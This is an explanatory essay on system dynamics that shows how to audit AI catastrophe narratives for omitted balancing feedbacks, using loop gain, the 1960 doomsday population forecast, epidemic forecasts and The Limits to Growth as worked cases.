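# Auditing AI catastrophe narratives for omitted balancing feedbacks

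## Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and what the audit asks

An AI catastrophe narrative is an account of how artificial intelligence could cause disaster for a whole society or for humanity. Some of these accounts are scenarios, which describe one possible future and need not be forecasts. Others are threat models, which set out the steps that could lead to a harm and the assumptions each step depends on. Many narratives of both kinds rely on a process that reinforces itself. In some, companies replace workers with AI, those workers spend less, and falling sales push companies to replace more workers. In others, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further.

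To audit an AI catastrophe narrative for omitted balancing feedbacks, the auditor looks for responses that would slow the process but that the author left out, such as a change of habit, a rise in price or a new law. The auditor then adds them and works out how far the story changes. Jedlička (2026) raises the complaint behind this audit in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contending that two scenarios of gradual catastrophe contain only feedback that makes the risk worse.

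The tools come from system dynamics, a modelling method that the engineer Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) recounts how he used his experience with control systems and aircraft simulators to study why inventories and orders in supply chains kept swinging up and down, which the people running them could not explain. Forrester's simulations traced the swings to the managers, who were not allowing for the effects of their own earlier decisions. Donella Meadows, who trained under Forrester at MIT, co-wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which made the World3 computer model famous, and later wrote an introductory textbook, *Thinking in Systems*. John Sterman, also at MIT, wrote *Business Dynamics*, the standard textbook of the field. A project at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, *Systems dynamics model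 for pausing AI* (2026), has already applied the method to AI policy by simulating a pause in AI development.

### The parts of a system

A household's credit card debt is a stock, a quantity that grows or shrinks over time. Purchases and interest add to it, and repayments reduce it. These are flows, which are always rates, such as dollars per month.

In a reinforcing loop, a change has effects that make the change larger. For example, a larger debt brings a larger interest charge, which increases the debt further. Engineers call this positive feedback whether the result is good or bad. The same loop benefits the saver in a savings account.

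The family's behaviour creates another loop. As the balance climbs, they get worried and buy less, which slows the climb. This is a balancing loop, or what engineers call negative feedback, in which a change triggers a response that reduces it. The family's cutting back is also a stabilizer, which here means any real mechanism that acts as a balancing loop on the danger in question.

The statement arrives once a month, so in March the family reacts to what they spent in February. The time between a change and the response to it is the delay. Meadows (2008) explains in *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a chapter of her textbook, that some delay is unavoidable because information about a stock can only alter what people do next. She also uses the example of debt, where a borrower has to repay fast enough to cover the interest that builds up during repayment.

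Anyone who models this debt also has to choose a model boundary, which separates what the model explains from what it takes as given and what it leaves out. The model might explain the balance and the family's spending from within, take the interest rate as given, and leave out the bank's freedom to raise it. Choosing the boundary takes judgement, and critics of Forrester's later model of cities complained that it reflected his assumptions and neglected those of the people who lived there. Modellers often leave a factor out because they have no data on it. Martin and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting its effect at zero, "probably the wrongest assumption of them all".

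### Reading a causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram is a set of named quantities with arrows between them. A plus sign on an arrow means that, other things equal, a rise in the quantity at the tail raises the quantity at the head, and a fall lowers it. A minus sign means that the two move in opposite directions. Two short strokes across an arrow mark a delay. Written out in a line, the two loops of the credit card debt look like this:

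- balance → (+) interest charged → (+) balance
- balance → (+) alarm → (−) purchases → (+) balance

To find the sign of a loop, count its minus signs. An even number, zero included, makes the loop reinforcing, and an odd number makes it balancing. So the interest loop is reinforcing and the alarm loop, with its single minus, is balancing. The layoff story from the opening is a better test of the rule:

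- layoffs → (−) household income → (+) company sales → (−) layoffs

There are two minus signs here, and the loop is reinforcing, because one reversal undoes the other.

Sterman, in *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, calls counting "the fast way" and warns that it is easy to mislabel an arrow or miscount. The right way, he says, is to imagine a small change in one quantity and follow its effects around the loop. For example, if layoffs rise, income falls, which reduces sales and leads to more layoffs.

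Another of his rules is that an arrow that could plausibly take either sign usually combines two separate paths, and the modeller should draw both. In his example, a higher price brings in more money per sale but reduces the number of sales. Similarly, an AI tool that doubles each worker's output cuts the number of workers a company needs for its present sales, but it may also lower the company's prices and so increase its sales. An author who draws only a negative arrow from "AI" to "jobs" has left out the path through prices, and possibly a stabilizing feedback with it.

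The other rule is that arrows must stand for causes, not correlations. Ice cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, but banning ice cream would not reduce murders. Correlations describe how a system has behaved so far, and Sterman notes that they can break down when a previously dormant loop becomes dominant, which is a problem for any forecast that extends a trend line.

### Three kinds of growth

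Let N be the size of some stock, t the time and r a constant growth rate. If the stock grows in proportion to itself, then

dN/dt = rN

and the result is exponential growth, which doubles the stock every 0.69/r units of time. Meadows gives the world population of 2007 as an example. There were 6.6 billion people, with about 21 births and 9 deaths a year for every 1,000 of them, so r was 0.012 and the doubling time about 58 years. Deaths are a balancing loop, but with both rates constant the births outweigh them by the same margin for ever. Put the death rate at 30 per 1,000 instead and the same equation gives a steady decline.

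Logistic growth adds a balancing loop that tightens as the stock grows:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the level at which growth stops. The growth rate per head is r(1 − N/K), where N is the stock. It falls linearly from about r when the stock is tiny to zero at K. The stock follows an S-shaped curve over time, which is steepest when the stock is half of K.

Exponential and logistic curves are very hard to tell apart in early data. At 1% of carrying capacity (K), the logistic curve's proportional growth rate is still 99% of the exponential one. If both curves start there, then by the time the exponential curve reaches K, the logistic curve has reached about half of K and its proportional growth rate has fallen by half. A narrative that extends the early part of a curve can therefore fit every observation to date and still omit the balancing loop that will matter most.

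Overshoot is growth past a sustainable level because the correcting response came late. A simple way to produce it is to let the balancing loop respond to the size of the stock some time ago:

dN/dt = rN(t) × (1 − N(t − τ)/K)

where τ is the delay. The stock can now pass K while the brake is still reacting to an earlier, smaller number. If K stays fixed and the delay is long enough, the stock then swings around it. More often, according to the University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation*, a teaching page that draws on Sterman's textbook, the growing stock affects the carrying capacity too. Then there may be no level to come back to.

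| Behaviour | Loop structure |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth | A reinforcing loop alone, or one that outweighs the balancing loops by a constant margin |
| Logistic growth | A reinforcing loop plus a balancing loop that tightens promptly as the stock grows |
| Overshoot, then oscillation | The same two loops, with a delay in the balancing one |
| Overshoot, then collapse | A balancing loop too late or too weak, and a stock that damages what sustains it |

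Meadows produces several of these patterns with one model of a fishery. As fish become scarce, catches fall, profits fall and owners stop buying boats. If that response is quick and strong, the fleet settles at a size the fish can support. If the boats have slightly better equipment and can still fill their nets when fish are scarce, the fleet and the fish swing up and down together. With even better equipment, the boats stay profitable until almost no fish are left, and both the fleet and the fish collapse. The balancing loop still exists in this last case, but it is too weak to act before the fish stock falls below the level from which it can recover.

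### Limits that respond and limits that don't

The family's credit card has a limit of, say, $5,000. The limit has no effect until the balance reaches it, and then the card stops working. It is a fixed limit, a constraint that does not respond to the danger. The family's alarm is a stabilizer because it grows with the balance. Meadows uses broader terms and counts every physical limit as part of a balancing loop, which is reasonable for her purposes. An audit has to distinguish fixed limits from stabilizers because they change a story in different ways.

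In Meadows's model of an oil company, the company starts with enough oil for 200 years at its initial rate of extraction, and its equipment grows by 5% a year. Extraction peaks after about 40 years. Doubling the oil in the ground delays the peak by only about 14 years, which is one doubling time at 5% growth. So a finite resource in a catastrophe narrative is not enough to rule out the catastrophe. Whether a feedback is balancing or reinforcing depends on every link in its loop. A rising oil price could stabilize extraction if it led buyers to use less. But when Meadows lets the price rise and holds demand steady, the extra profit pays for more drilling and the oil runs down faster at the end.

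A balancing loop can have bad effects. The death rate and the leak of heat from a warm house in winter are both balancing loops. Martin and colleagues describe a lending system in which defaults lower a group's average credit score, so the group receives fewer loans and has fewer defaults. The loop holds defaults down by shutting people out of borrowing.

### The loop-gain rule

Signs give the direction of a loop's effect. Its size depends on the loop gain, g: the change that returns after one trip round the loop, divided by the change that started it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 100 layoffs cut spending by enough to cause 60 more. The gain is 0.6. Those 60 cause 36, the 36 cause about 22, and so on. For a starting shock of 1, the total S is

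S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiply both sides by g and subtract the result from the first line. Everything on the right cancels except the 1, which leaves S − gS = 1, or

S = 1/(1 − g)

The cancelling works only if the later terms shrink towards zero. When g is 1, every round adds as much as the original shock, so the total grows without bound. It grows even faster when g is above 1, because each round is bigger than the one before.

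*Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2009) derives the same formula for the climate without counting rounds. The final response, S, must equal the direct effect of the shock plus the feedback from that response, so S = 1 + gS. (Roe calls g the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for S.) This derivation also covers balancing loops with a gain below −1, where the round-by-round sum would swing ever wider, as long as the response acts smoothly and without much delay.

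A gain of 0.6 gives 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the 100 layoffs end as 250. Frierson (2025), in *Feedback*, a chapter of an open textbook on climate change, also puts the combined gain of the climate feedbacks at about 0.6. With these feedbacks, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3 °C instead of about 1.2 °C.

Gains add up, so a balancing response of 0.3 enters as −0.3. It lowers the net gain from 0.6 to 0.3 and the total from 2.5 to 1.43 times the original shock, or 143 layoffs. With a gain of 1.1 and no balancing response, the total would pass 18 times the original shock after ten further rounds and keep growing. The same response would lower that gain to 0.8, and the total would level off at 5 times the shock.

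| Gain without the stabilizer | Total | Gain with a response of 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | −0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1.5 | no limit | 1.2 | no limit |

An omitted stabilizer matters most when the gain, g, is near one. If g is far below one, amplification is small even without the stabilizer, and if g is far above one, a modest stabilizer slows the runaway but does not stop it. Roe shows that the effect of a small error in g grows with the square of the amplification, so an error of 0.01 changes the amplification by about 0.06 when g is 0.6 and by about 1 when g is 0.9. Omitting a reinforcing loop causes the same kind of error in the other direction. Two loops with gains of 0.4 each together multiply a shock by 5, in Frierson's example, and adding a third with a gain of only 0.2 removes the limit on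 growth.

A causal loop diagram shows whether each effect is positive or negative, but not how large it is. The diagram alone therefore can't establish that a reinforcing loop will cause a runaway or that a balancing loop will prevent one.

The rule is also less reliable when g is close to one, because it treats g as a constant, whereas in most real systems the gain changes as the disturbance grows. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, criticise earlier work by Roe and a co-author on this ground. When they keep the next term in the equation, the response at a gain of one is finite, and a small push produces a very large response only near a tipping point, where the system jumps from one stable state to another. The 10 and the 5 in the table are therefore best read as signs that the answer is sensitive, not as predictions.

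A total with no limit also needs careful interpretation. No real quantity grows for ever, and Roe takes an infinite answer to mean that the model lacks whatever process would eventually end the growth. That is a good reason to look for the missing process, but not to assume the outcome would be harmless, since an epidemic also ends when the virus runs out of people to infect.

### The audit's three questions

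An auditor puts these questions to every reinforcing loop in a narrative:

1. Which stabilizers act on this loop?
2. How strong and how fast are they?
3. What must be true for them to fail?

Auditors find stabilizers mostly by looking outside the model boundary, at the quantities the author has treated as given. Meadows tells readers to ask of any scenario "What is driving the driving factors?", which means checking whether the growing danger would change each of those quantities. If a story holds wages, laws or public opinion constant while everything else changes drastically, those are the places to start.

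In *Places to Intervene in a System*, Meadows (1999) measures the strength of a balancing loop against the effect it has to correct, and the length of a delay against the pace at which the system changes. For an audit, this means comparing the balancing loop's gain with the reinforcing loop's, and its delay with the time the reinforcing loop takes to complete a cycle. A law that takes three years to pass may be quick enough for a loop that cycles once a decade but too slow for one that cycles every month. A faster reaction can also make a system less stable. In one of Meadows's models, a car dealer who corrects her shortfalls sooner makes the swings in her stock worse, because deliveries from the factory still lag behind her orders.

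The question about failure keeps the audit from becoming a search for reassurance. Meadows writes that every balancing loop has a breakdown point, beyond which other loops overpower it. Her example is a thermostat in a leaky house. On a mild day the furnace replaces the heat that escapes. On a very cold night the thermostat still works perfectly, but the room cools because the furnace is too small to keep up, even at full power. An author can argue for a catastrophe in the same way, by naming the stabilizer, giving the conditions under which it is too weak or too late, and explaining why those conditions are likely to hold.

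## People change their behaviour: the population forecast for 2026 and epidemic forecasts

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. By that autumn there were about 8.3 billion people, and demographers in dozens of countries were worrying about too few births, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The forecast is a good test case for an audit because von Foerster and his colleagues deliberately took a balancing loop out of the standard model, explained why, and replaced it with an equation that anyone can check by hand.

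### How a population becomes infinite

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" starts from the equation for exponential growth, dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is the growth rate per head. In the logistic model, crowding lowers a as N rises. The paper accepts this for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes, which have to compete for food and space.

People, they argued, are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population could then protect itself better from hazards and live better, so its growth rate would rise. The authors pointed to the growth of cities and of mass communication as evidence, and replaced the crowding term with this:

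a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), and integrating gives

N = K/T^k

where T is the number of years left until a fixed date and K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. When T reaches zero, N is infinite.

The case k = 1 shows why. The growth rate per head is then proportional to the population, so when the population doubles, the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 34 years, the next takes 17, the one after that 8.5, and the whole endless series fits into 68 years. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, and it comes from an extra reinforcing loop on top of ordinary births:

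- population → (+) cooperation → (+) growth rate per head → (+) population

Arguments about AI that speeds up AI research rely on a similar loop.

### How good the fit was

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" uses 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, left after excluding those that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit was K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990, with the population predicted to become infinite in 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7%.

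The exact day was a joke. The forecast date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

The authors also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. All three tests use data from before the balancing loop took hold, so the apparent convergence can't show whether the reinforcing loop would go on dominating.

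The formula also fails when extended into the past, where it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. So they knew the formula held only under certain conditions, and those conditions could also end in the future. Yakovenko more recently fitted data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found this fast hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000, with slower growth before that.

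### When the curve failed

In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising that to the power 0.990 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. The formula also implies a growth rate of 0.99/T, or about 1.5% for that year.

The table compares the formula with the real figures. The 1960 and 1970 figures are World Bank data from FRED's *Population, Total for World* and *Population Growth for World*, and the later ones come from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024).

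| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.4% (1961) |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% | 1.0% |

For its first few decades, the forecast looked too cautious. *Papers on World Population* lists a note that Umpleby published in *Science* in 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Even in 2000 the formula was only 12% too high, but by 2020 it gave more than three times the actual population. With doomsday moved to 2032, the late end of the margin of error, the same K and k give about 15 billion people for 2020, which is still far too high.

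Later writers disagree about when the curve failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026) that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Shendruk (2026) also writes, in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, that it held until the 1990s.

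The formula assumes that population growth keeps speeding up, but the real growth rate peaked in 1963, at 2.1% a year in the World Bank's figures. By about 1980 the formula implied a rate above that peak, while the real rate was falling. The total stayed close to the curve for another decade or so because the population had started above it. Anyone who checked the growth rate as well as the total could have seen the problem more than ten years sooner.

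### Why people had fewer children

Until 1965 the average woman had about five children. The figure is now 2.25, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate* gives three main reasons:

- Women gained access to education and paid work, so having a large family meant giving up more.
- Fewer children died, so parents no longer needed as many births to end up with the family they wanted.
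- Children became more expensive to raise, partly because fewer of them worked.

Some of the evidence on education is causal. Educational subsidies in Kenya reduced teenage pregnancies, and a study of Nigeria's introduction of universal primary schooling estimated that each extra year of education reduced a woman's early births by 0.26.

Von Foerster and his colleagues had treated the growth rate as a rough measure of living standards, so that better lives meant faster growth. This is the kind of arrow that Sterman warns about, because it combines two paths:

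- population → (+) cooperation → (+) living standards → (−) deaths → (−) population
- population → (+) cooperation → (+) living standards → (−) births → (+) population

The loop through deaths is reinforcing, and the loop through births is balancing. *World Population Growth Rates*, a page from the US Census Bureau, fits this account, attributing the rise in growth up to the early 1960s to falling mortality and the decline afterwards to later marriage and better access to contraception. The forecast for 2026 used a curve fitted to a period when the loop through deaths dominated.

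The formula would have failed at some point anyway. Growth of 14% a year requires at least 140 births a year for every 1,000 people, nearly seven times the rate in 2007, and pregnancy takes nine months however well people live. But this fixed biological limit would have allowed much faster growth than the world has seen. Growth slowed long before reaching it because people chose to have smaller families.

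Fertility also fell faster than a historian might have guessed in 1960. Going from more than six children per woman to fewer than three took 95 years in the United Kingdom, but 11 in China and 10 in Iran.

The total population responds more slowly than the birth rate because the large generations already born will have children. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to keep growing to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A stabilizer can therefore work well even while the quantity it acts on keeps rising for decades.

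The causes are less settled than the list above suggests. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces a summary of work by economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who fitted a model to 236 countries. They find that recent declines are concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, and that none of the usual explanations can account for this pattern. Education may therefore be a poor explanation for the present decline, even if it explains much of the historical one.

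They also estimate that global fertility is now probably below replacement, the level that keeps a population steady in the long run, and find no country where the downward trend is levelling off. Unlike a thermostat, which has a set temperature, parents who choose a small family for their own reasons have no target for world population, so nothing guarantees that the fall will stop at a convenient level.

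### The stabilizer the authors proposed

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the paper's last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by controlling fertility. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that this would mean roughly halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned suggestions already in circulation, including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families.

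Fertility has since fallen to about the level they named, mostly without any such mechanism. Even in China, most of the decline came before the one-child policy. They chose the right variable and roughly the right target, but assumed that someone would have to design the control.

Researchers still dispute how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant the forecast. In autumn 2026, *Science* published Javier Birchenall's retrospective, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026) writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the retrospective credits the original paper's modelling and early successes and describes its failure, but misses that it was written tongue in cheek. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted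 to show that extrapolation is hopeless when a system can adapt, and that people should act on population growth before finite resources forced them to.

The paper supports much of Rocha's account. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and its authors wanted people to take control. But Rocha also says von Foerster suggested that social or natural limits would produce the control mechanism, which is harder to find in the text. The paper mocks optimists for hoping that "somehow, something" would stop the growth. The growth did stop, largely because of many people's private decisions.

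Some newer models still treat the slowdown as a matter of curve shape. Yakovenko adds a term that keeps the population finite, and predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. United Nations figures have already passed that number, though he fitted his curve to World Bank data, which are slightly lower. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, find that the growth pattern of the mid-twentieth century would have led to a new doomsday as early as 2053. They note that growth changed character around 1970, possibly because of education, but education isn't a variable in their equation, so they can't use it to identify what would keep growth on its present path or what might change that path.

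### Ebola: a projection with the response switched off

Families changed over decades, but in an epidemic the response has to come within weeks. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. It is the loop gain of contagion, so an epidemic grows only while R is above 1. People can lower R by keeping their distance, and governments can lower it by closing schools or isolating the sick.

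In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, assuming no further intervention or change in people's behaviour. The two countries reported about 25,000 cases over the whole epidemic.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 1.4 million included a correction for unreported cases. Without it, the projection was about 550,000, or roughly 22 times the reported total. The CDC also modelled a scenario in which the epidemic would fade once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were less likely to infect people. The 1.4 million projection assumed that nobody would respond to the epidemic, so it was a poor guide once people did.

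Behaviour can't take all the credit for the difference. Governments and aid organisations built treatment units and trained burial teams, while many families stopped washing their dead and avoided touching the sick. These changes also depended on each other, since a burial team is of little use if families hide the body. The CDC's high figure assumed away new intervention and new behaviour together, so comparing it with the final count can't show how much each of them contributed. (The projection may also have helped to bring in the aid, which is a separate complication.)

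### COVID-19: testing the missing loop

For COVID-19, researchers removed the behavioural response on its own and measured the effect on forecasts. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) began with 61 models that research groups had submitted to a CDC collection. These models had produced 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths in the United States between April 2020 and March 2021, made 1 to 20 weeks ahead.

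The study grouped the models by method and compared their errors with those of a simple rule that future deaths will equal the latest figure. Up to about a month ahead, models that fitted curves to past data did better than most models of transmission. Beyond four or five weeks, the order reversed. On average, the best group was the models that simulated transmission and also adjusted their starting point to the latest data before each forecast.

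Very few models let the epidemic change people's behaviour. Several assumed that current restrictions would continue, or that R would drift back to 1. Only one could be confirmed to generate the response itself, by turning restrictions on when projected deaths in a place passed 8 per million people per day.

These comparisons are correlations, and good models differ from bad ones in many ways. So the authors built a deliberately simple model, SEIRb, which moves people through four groups: susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed. The b stands for behaviour. The rate of transmission, β, is

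β = β₀w / (1 + αf)^γ

where β₀ is the rate when nobody is alarmed, w adjusts for the weather, and f is the death rate as people perceive it, which lags behind the real one. The constants α and γ set how strongly people react. With γ = 1, for example, transmission halves when αf reaches 1. The model also allows people to take precautions faster than they abandon them.

For each of 46 weeks, the authors fitted the model only to earlier data, forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead in 53 states and territories, and compared the forecasts with actual deaths. They then repeated this with one feature of the model removed at a time.

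The full model beat the combined forecast, which was the median of all the forecasts. That is a demanding standard, since *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* found that a combined forecast was more consistently accurate than individual models. For forecasts more than five weeks ahead, SEIRb ranked second among the individual models. Without the behavioural loop, it did significantly worse than the combined forecast and worse than most of the individual models. Of the features tested, this loop made the most difference. Adjusting the starting point helped only for about the first eight weeks.

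The loop also explains why simply predicting no change beat many of the modellers' forecasts. When deaths rise, people become cautious and R falls below 1. When deaths drop, they relax and R rises again. R therefore keeps returning to about 1, where the number of cases stays roughly level.

*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* also found that many models of transmission greatly overestimated the spread, even within the first four weeks. It suggests that responses by individuals and governments are the likely reason exponential growth rarely lasted.

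Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb after the events and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped them. Epidemics in different states were connected, so the 53 locations are not 53 independent tests. The forecasts also date from before mass vaccination and the Delta variant changed the course of the pandemic. But the version without the behavioural loop was also built with hindsight, so hindsight is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two.

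Even with a stabilizer of this kind, people go on dying at a steady rate when R settles at 1, and that rate depends partly on how many deaths it takes to make people careful. An auditor who adds such a loop to a catastrophe narrative has a reason to doubt endless growth, but still has to ask how much damage people will tolerate before they react.

### What made people respond

People in the epidemics could see the danger. In SEIRb, behaviour depends on perceived deaths, so the same population would respond more weakly and slowly to a threat that kills late or whose victims nobody counts. The move to smaller families didn't depend on seeing a danger, because a couple with two children instead of six had more money and time for each child, whether or not they had heard of overpopulation.

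People could also act individually, without needing an agreement with others. Someone who stays at home during an outbreak is safer even if the neighbours go out, and a small family is cheaper to raise even if everyone else has a large one. There is much less reason to expect the same response when people can reduce a danger only by acting together and whoever acts first loses by it.

The law can limit even private choices. MacEachern (2026, *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*) found a letter in von Foerster's papers from a woman in Nova Scotia who had read about the forecast in November 1960. She was middle-aged, had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated", but unreliable birth control and the law left them no real choice. Within weeks of the paper's publication, she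 had described the balancing loop missing from the forecast and what was weakening it. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she wrote.

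## Prices and substitution: The Limits to Growth and forecasts of resource exhaustion

When copper becomes expensive, a plumber can switch to plastic pipe without knowing how much copper is left in the ground. People respond to prices without seeing any danger or coordinating with their neighbours, so a forecaster who counts only resources and population can easily miss the response. Critics have made this complaint about *The Limits to Growth* since it came out in 1972. In 1976, *Limits to the Growth Debate*, published in *Resources*, called the study defective for neglecting prices, among many other things.

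### How a price slows depletion

When a material runs short, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it, mining companies look for more, and substitutes that were too expensive to develop become worth the money. As causal loops:

- use → (−) stock left → (−) price → (−) use
- price → (+) exploration and new mines → (+) supply → (−) price
- price → (+) investment in substitutes → (−) demand for the scarce material → (+) price

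All three are balancing loops.

Economists measure buyers' response to price with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, P, then use is proportional to P^(−e). Cutting use by a tenth then requires the price to rise to 0.9^(−1/e) times its old level. The price nearly triples if the elasticity is 0.1, but rises by only about 23% if it is 0.5.

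The price elasticity of demand usually grows with time, because people can drive less this week but need years to replace their cars and furnaces. After the oil price quadrupled in 1973–74, economists disagreed about how much this would reduce energy demand. With six more years of data, William Nordhaus (1980) concluded that energy demand was "highly unresponsive to price" in the short run. Even so, growth in energy consumption had slowed in every sector of the US economy.

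The Office of Technology Assessment's *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy*, a report to the US Congress, describes a test of the price loop in the World Integrated Model, which divided the world into ten regions that traded with one another. When the modelers fixed the price of oil at a low level, the rich countries' economies declined catastrophically once the oil ran out, because nobody had a reason to develop substitutes in time. Exporters and importers both did better when the price rose gradually, but every region was worse off when it rose too far.

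The loop breaks down where nobody owns what is running out. A factory that dirties the air pays nothing for the clean air it uses up, unless a government makes it pay, so clean air gets scarcer without getting dearer. The loop is also weak where there is no substitute. Crops can't grow without phosphorus, so a high price may persuade farmers to waste less of it but not to do without. And investment may come late. A new copper mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, so a shortage can last for years, and then the companies that responded to it may all open their mines at once and cause a glut. (Computing power has a price too, which could make it a brake on automation.)

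A predicted substitute can also fail to come into wide use. Nordhaus (1973) reasoned that if the world were heading for a resource collapse, it would probably appear first in energy. He introduced the idea of a "backstop technology", an expensive but practically inexhaustible substitute whose cost caps the price of the scarce fuel. His main candidate was the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it burns. Half a century later, breeder reactors still supply almost none of the world's energy.

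### What World3 contains

In June 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials worried about the world's long-term problems. According to *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), he sketched a model of the whole world on the flight home. He published a version, World2, in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*, while his colleague Dennis Meadows led a team that expanded it into World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, considers the two models essentially the same in structure and conclusions. The difference matters here mainly because some critics tested World2 and others World3.

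World3 simulates the years 1900 to 2100. It has about 150 equations, and its main stocks are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, nonrenewable resources and pollution. A single stock represents all nonrenewable resources, from coal to diamonds. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more capital produces more output, some of which becomes new capital.

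Depletion acts on growth through a longer loop:

- capital → (+) output → (+) resource use → (−) resources left → (−) share of capital needed for extraction → (−) investment → (+) capital

World3 has a balancing loop that responds to scarcity, but it works by reducing investment in industry rather than by moving buyers to substitutes. In the model's published equations, extraction takes 5% of industrial capital as long as at least 60% of the original resources remain. With 40% left it takes 20%, and with 20% left it takes 70%. The model has no explicit price that could lead people to economise earlier.

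The team did study prices separately, in a smaller model of a single metal resembling chromium. There was enough of the metal for 400 years at the 1970 rate of use. As the ore got poorer, the price rose, and users economised and switched to other metals for 60% of the original uses. The metal lasted 125 years, compared with about 95 if use had kept growing exponentially. Doubling the ore added only another 20 years. So the team had modelled substitution, as *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* also points out in the book's defence, but they didn't expect it to change the outcome much.

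World3 overshoots because many of its responses come late. Pollutants take years to reach people and harm them, and families take a generation or two to adjust their size to a higher income. Even after fertility falls below replacement, the population can grow for up to 70 years.

The standard run assumes the world carries on as it did before 1970. Population and industry keep growing until extracting resources takes so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out machines. Industry collapses, and so do the farms and hospitals that depend on it for fertiliser and equipment. The population keeps rising for a while, then falls as the death rate climbs.

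The team then tried to prevent the collapse, mostly by adding one improvement to another:

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Depletion of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| The same, with recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
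| The same, with farm yields doubled | Pollution, because industry grows so large |
| The same, with perfect voluntary birth control | Depletion, pollution and falling food production together |
| New technology plus deliberate limits on population and capital, from 1975 | No collapse |
| The same policies, from 2000 | Shortages of food and resources before 2100 |

### Did the book predict exhaustion before 2000?

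In the model runs in *The Limits to Growth*, collapse comes in the twenty-first century. Many people wrongly remember the book as predicting that the world would run out of oil and metals before the end of the twentieth. *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* quotes the researcher Graham Turner on how far this false claim has spread, even into peer-reviewed journals. *Beyond the Limits*, Natural Capitalism Solutions' summary of the 1992 update, describes a main scenario in which 80% of the resources are still in the ground in 1990.

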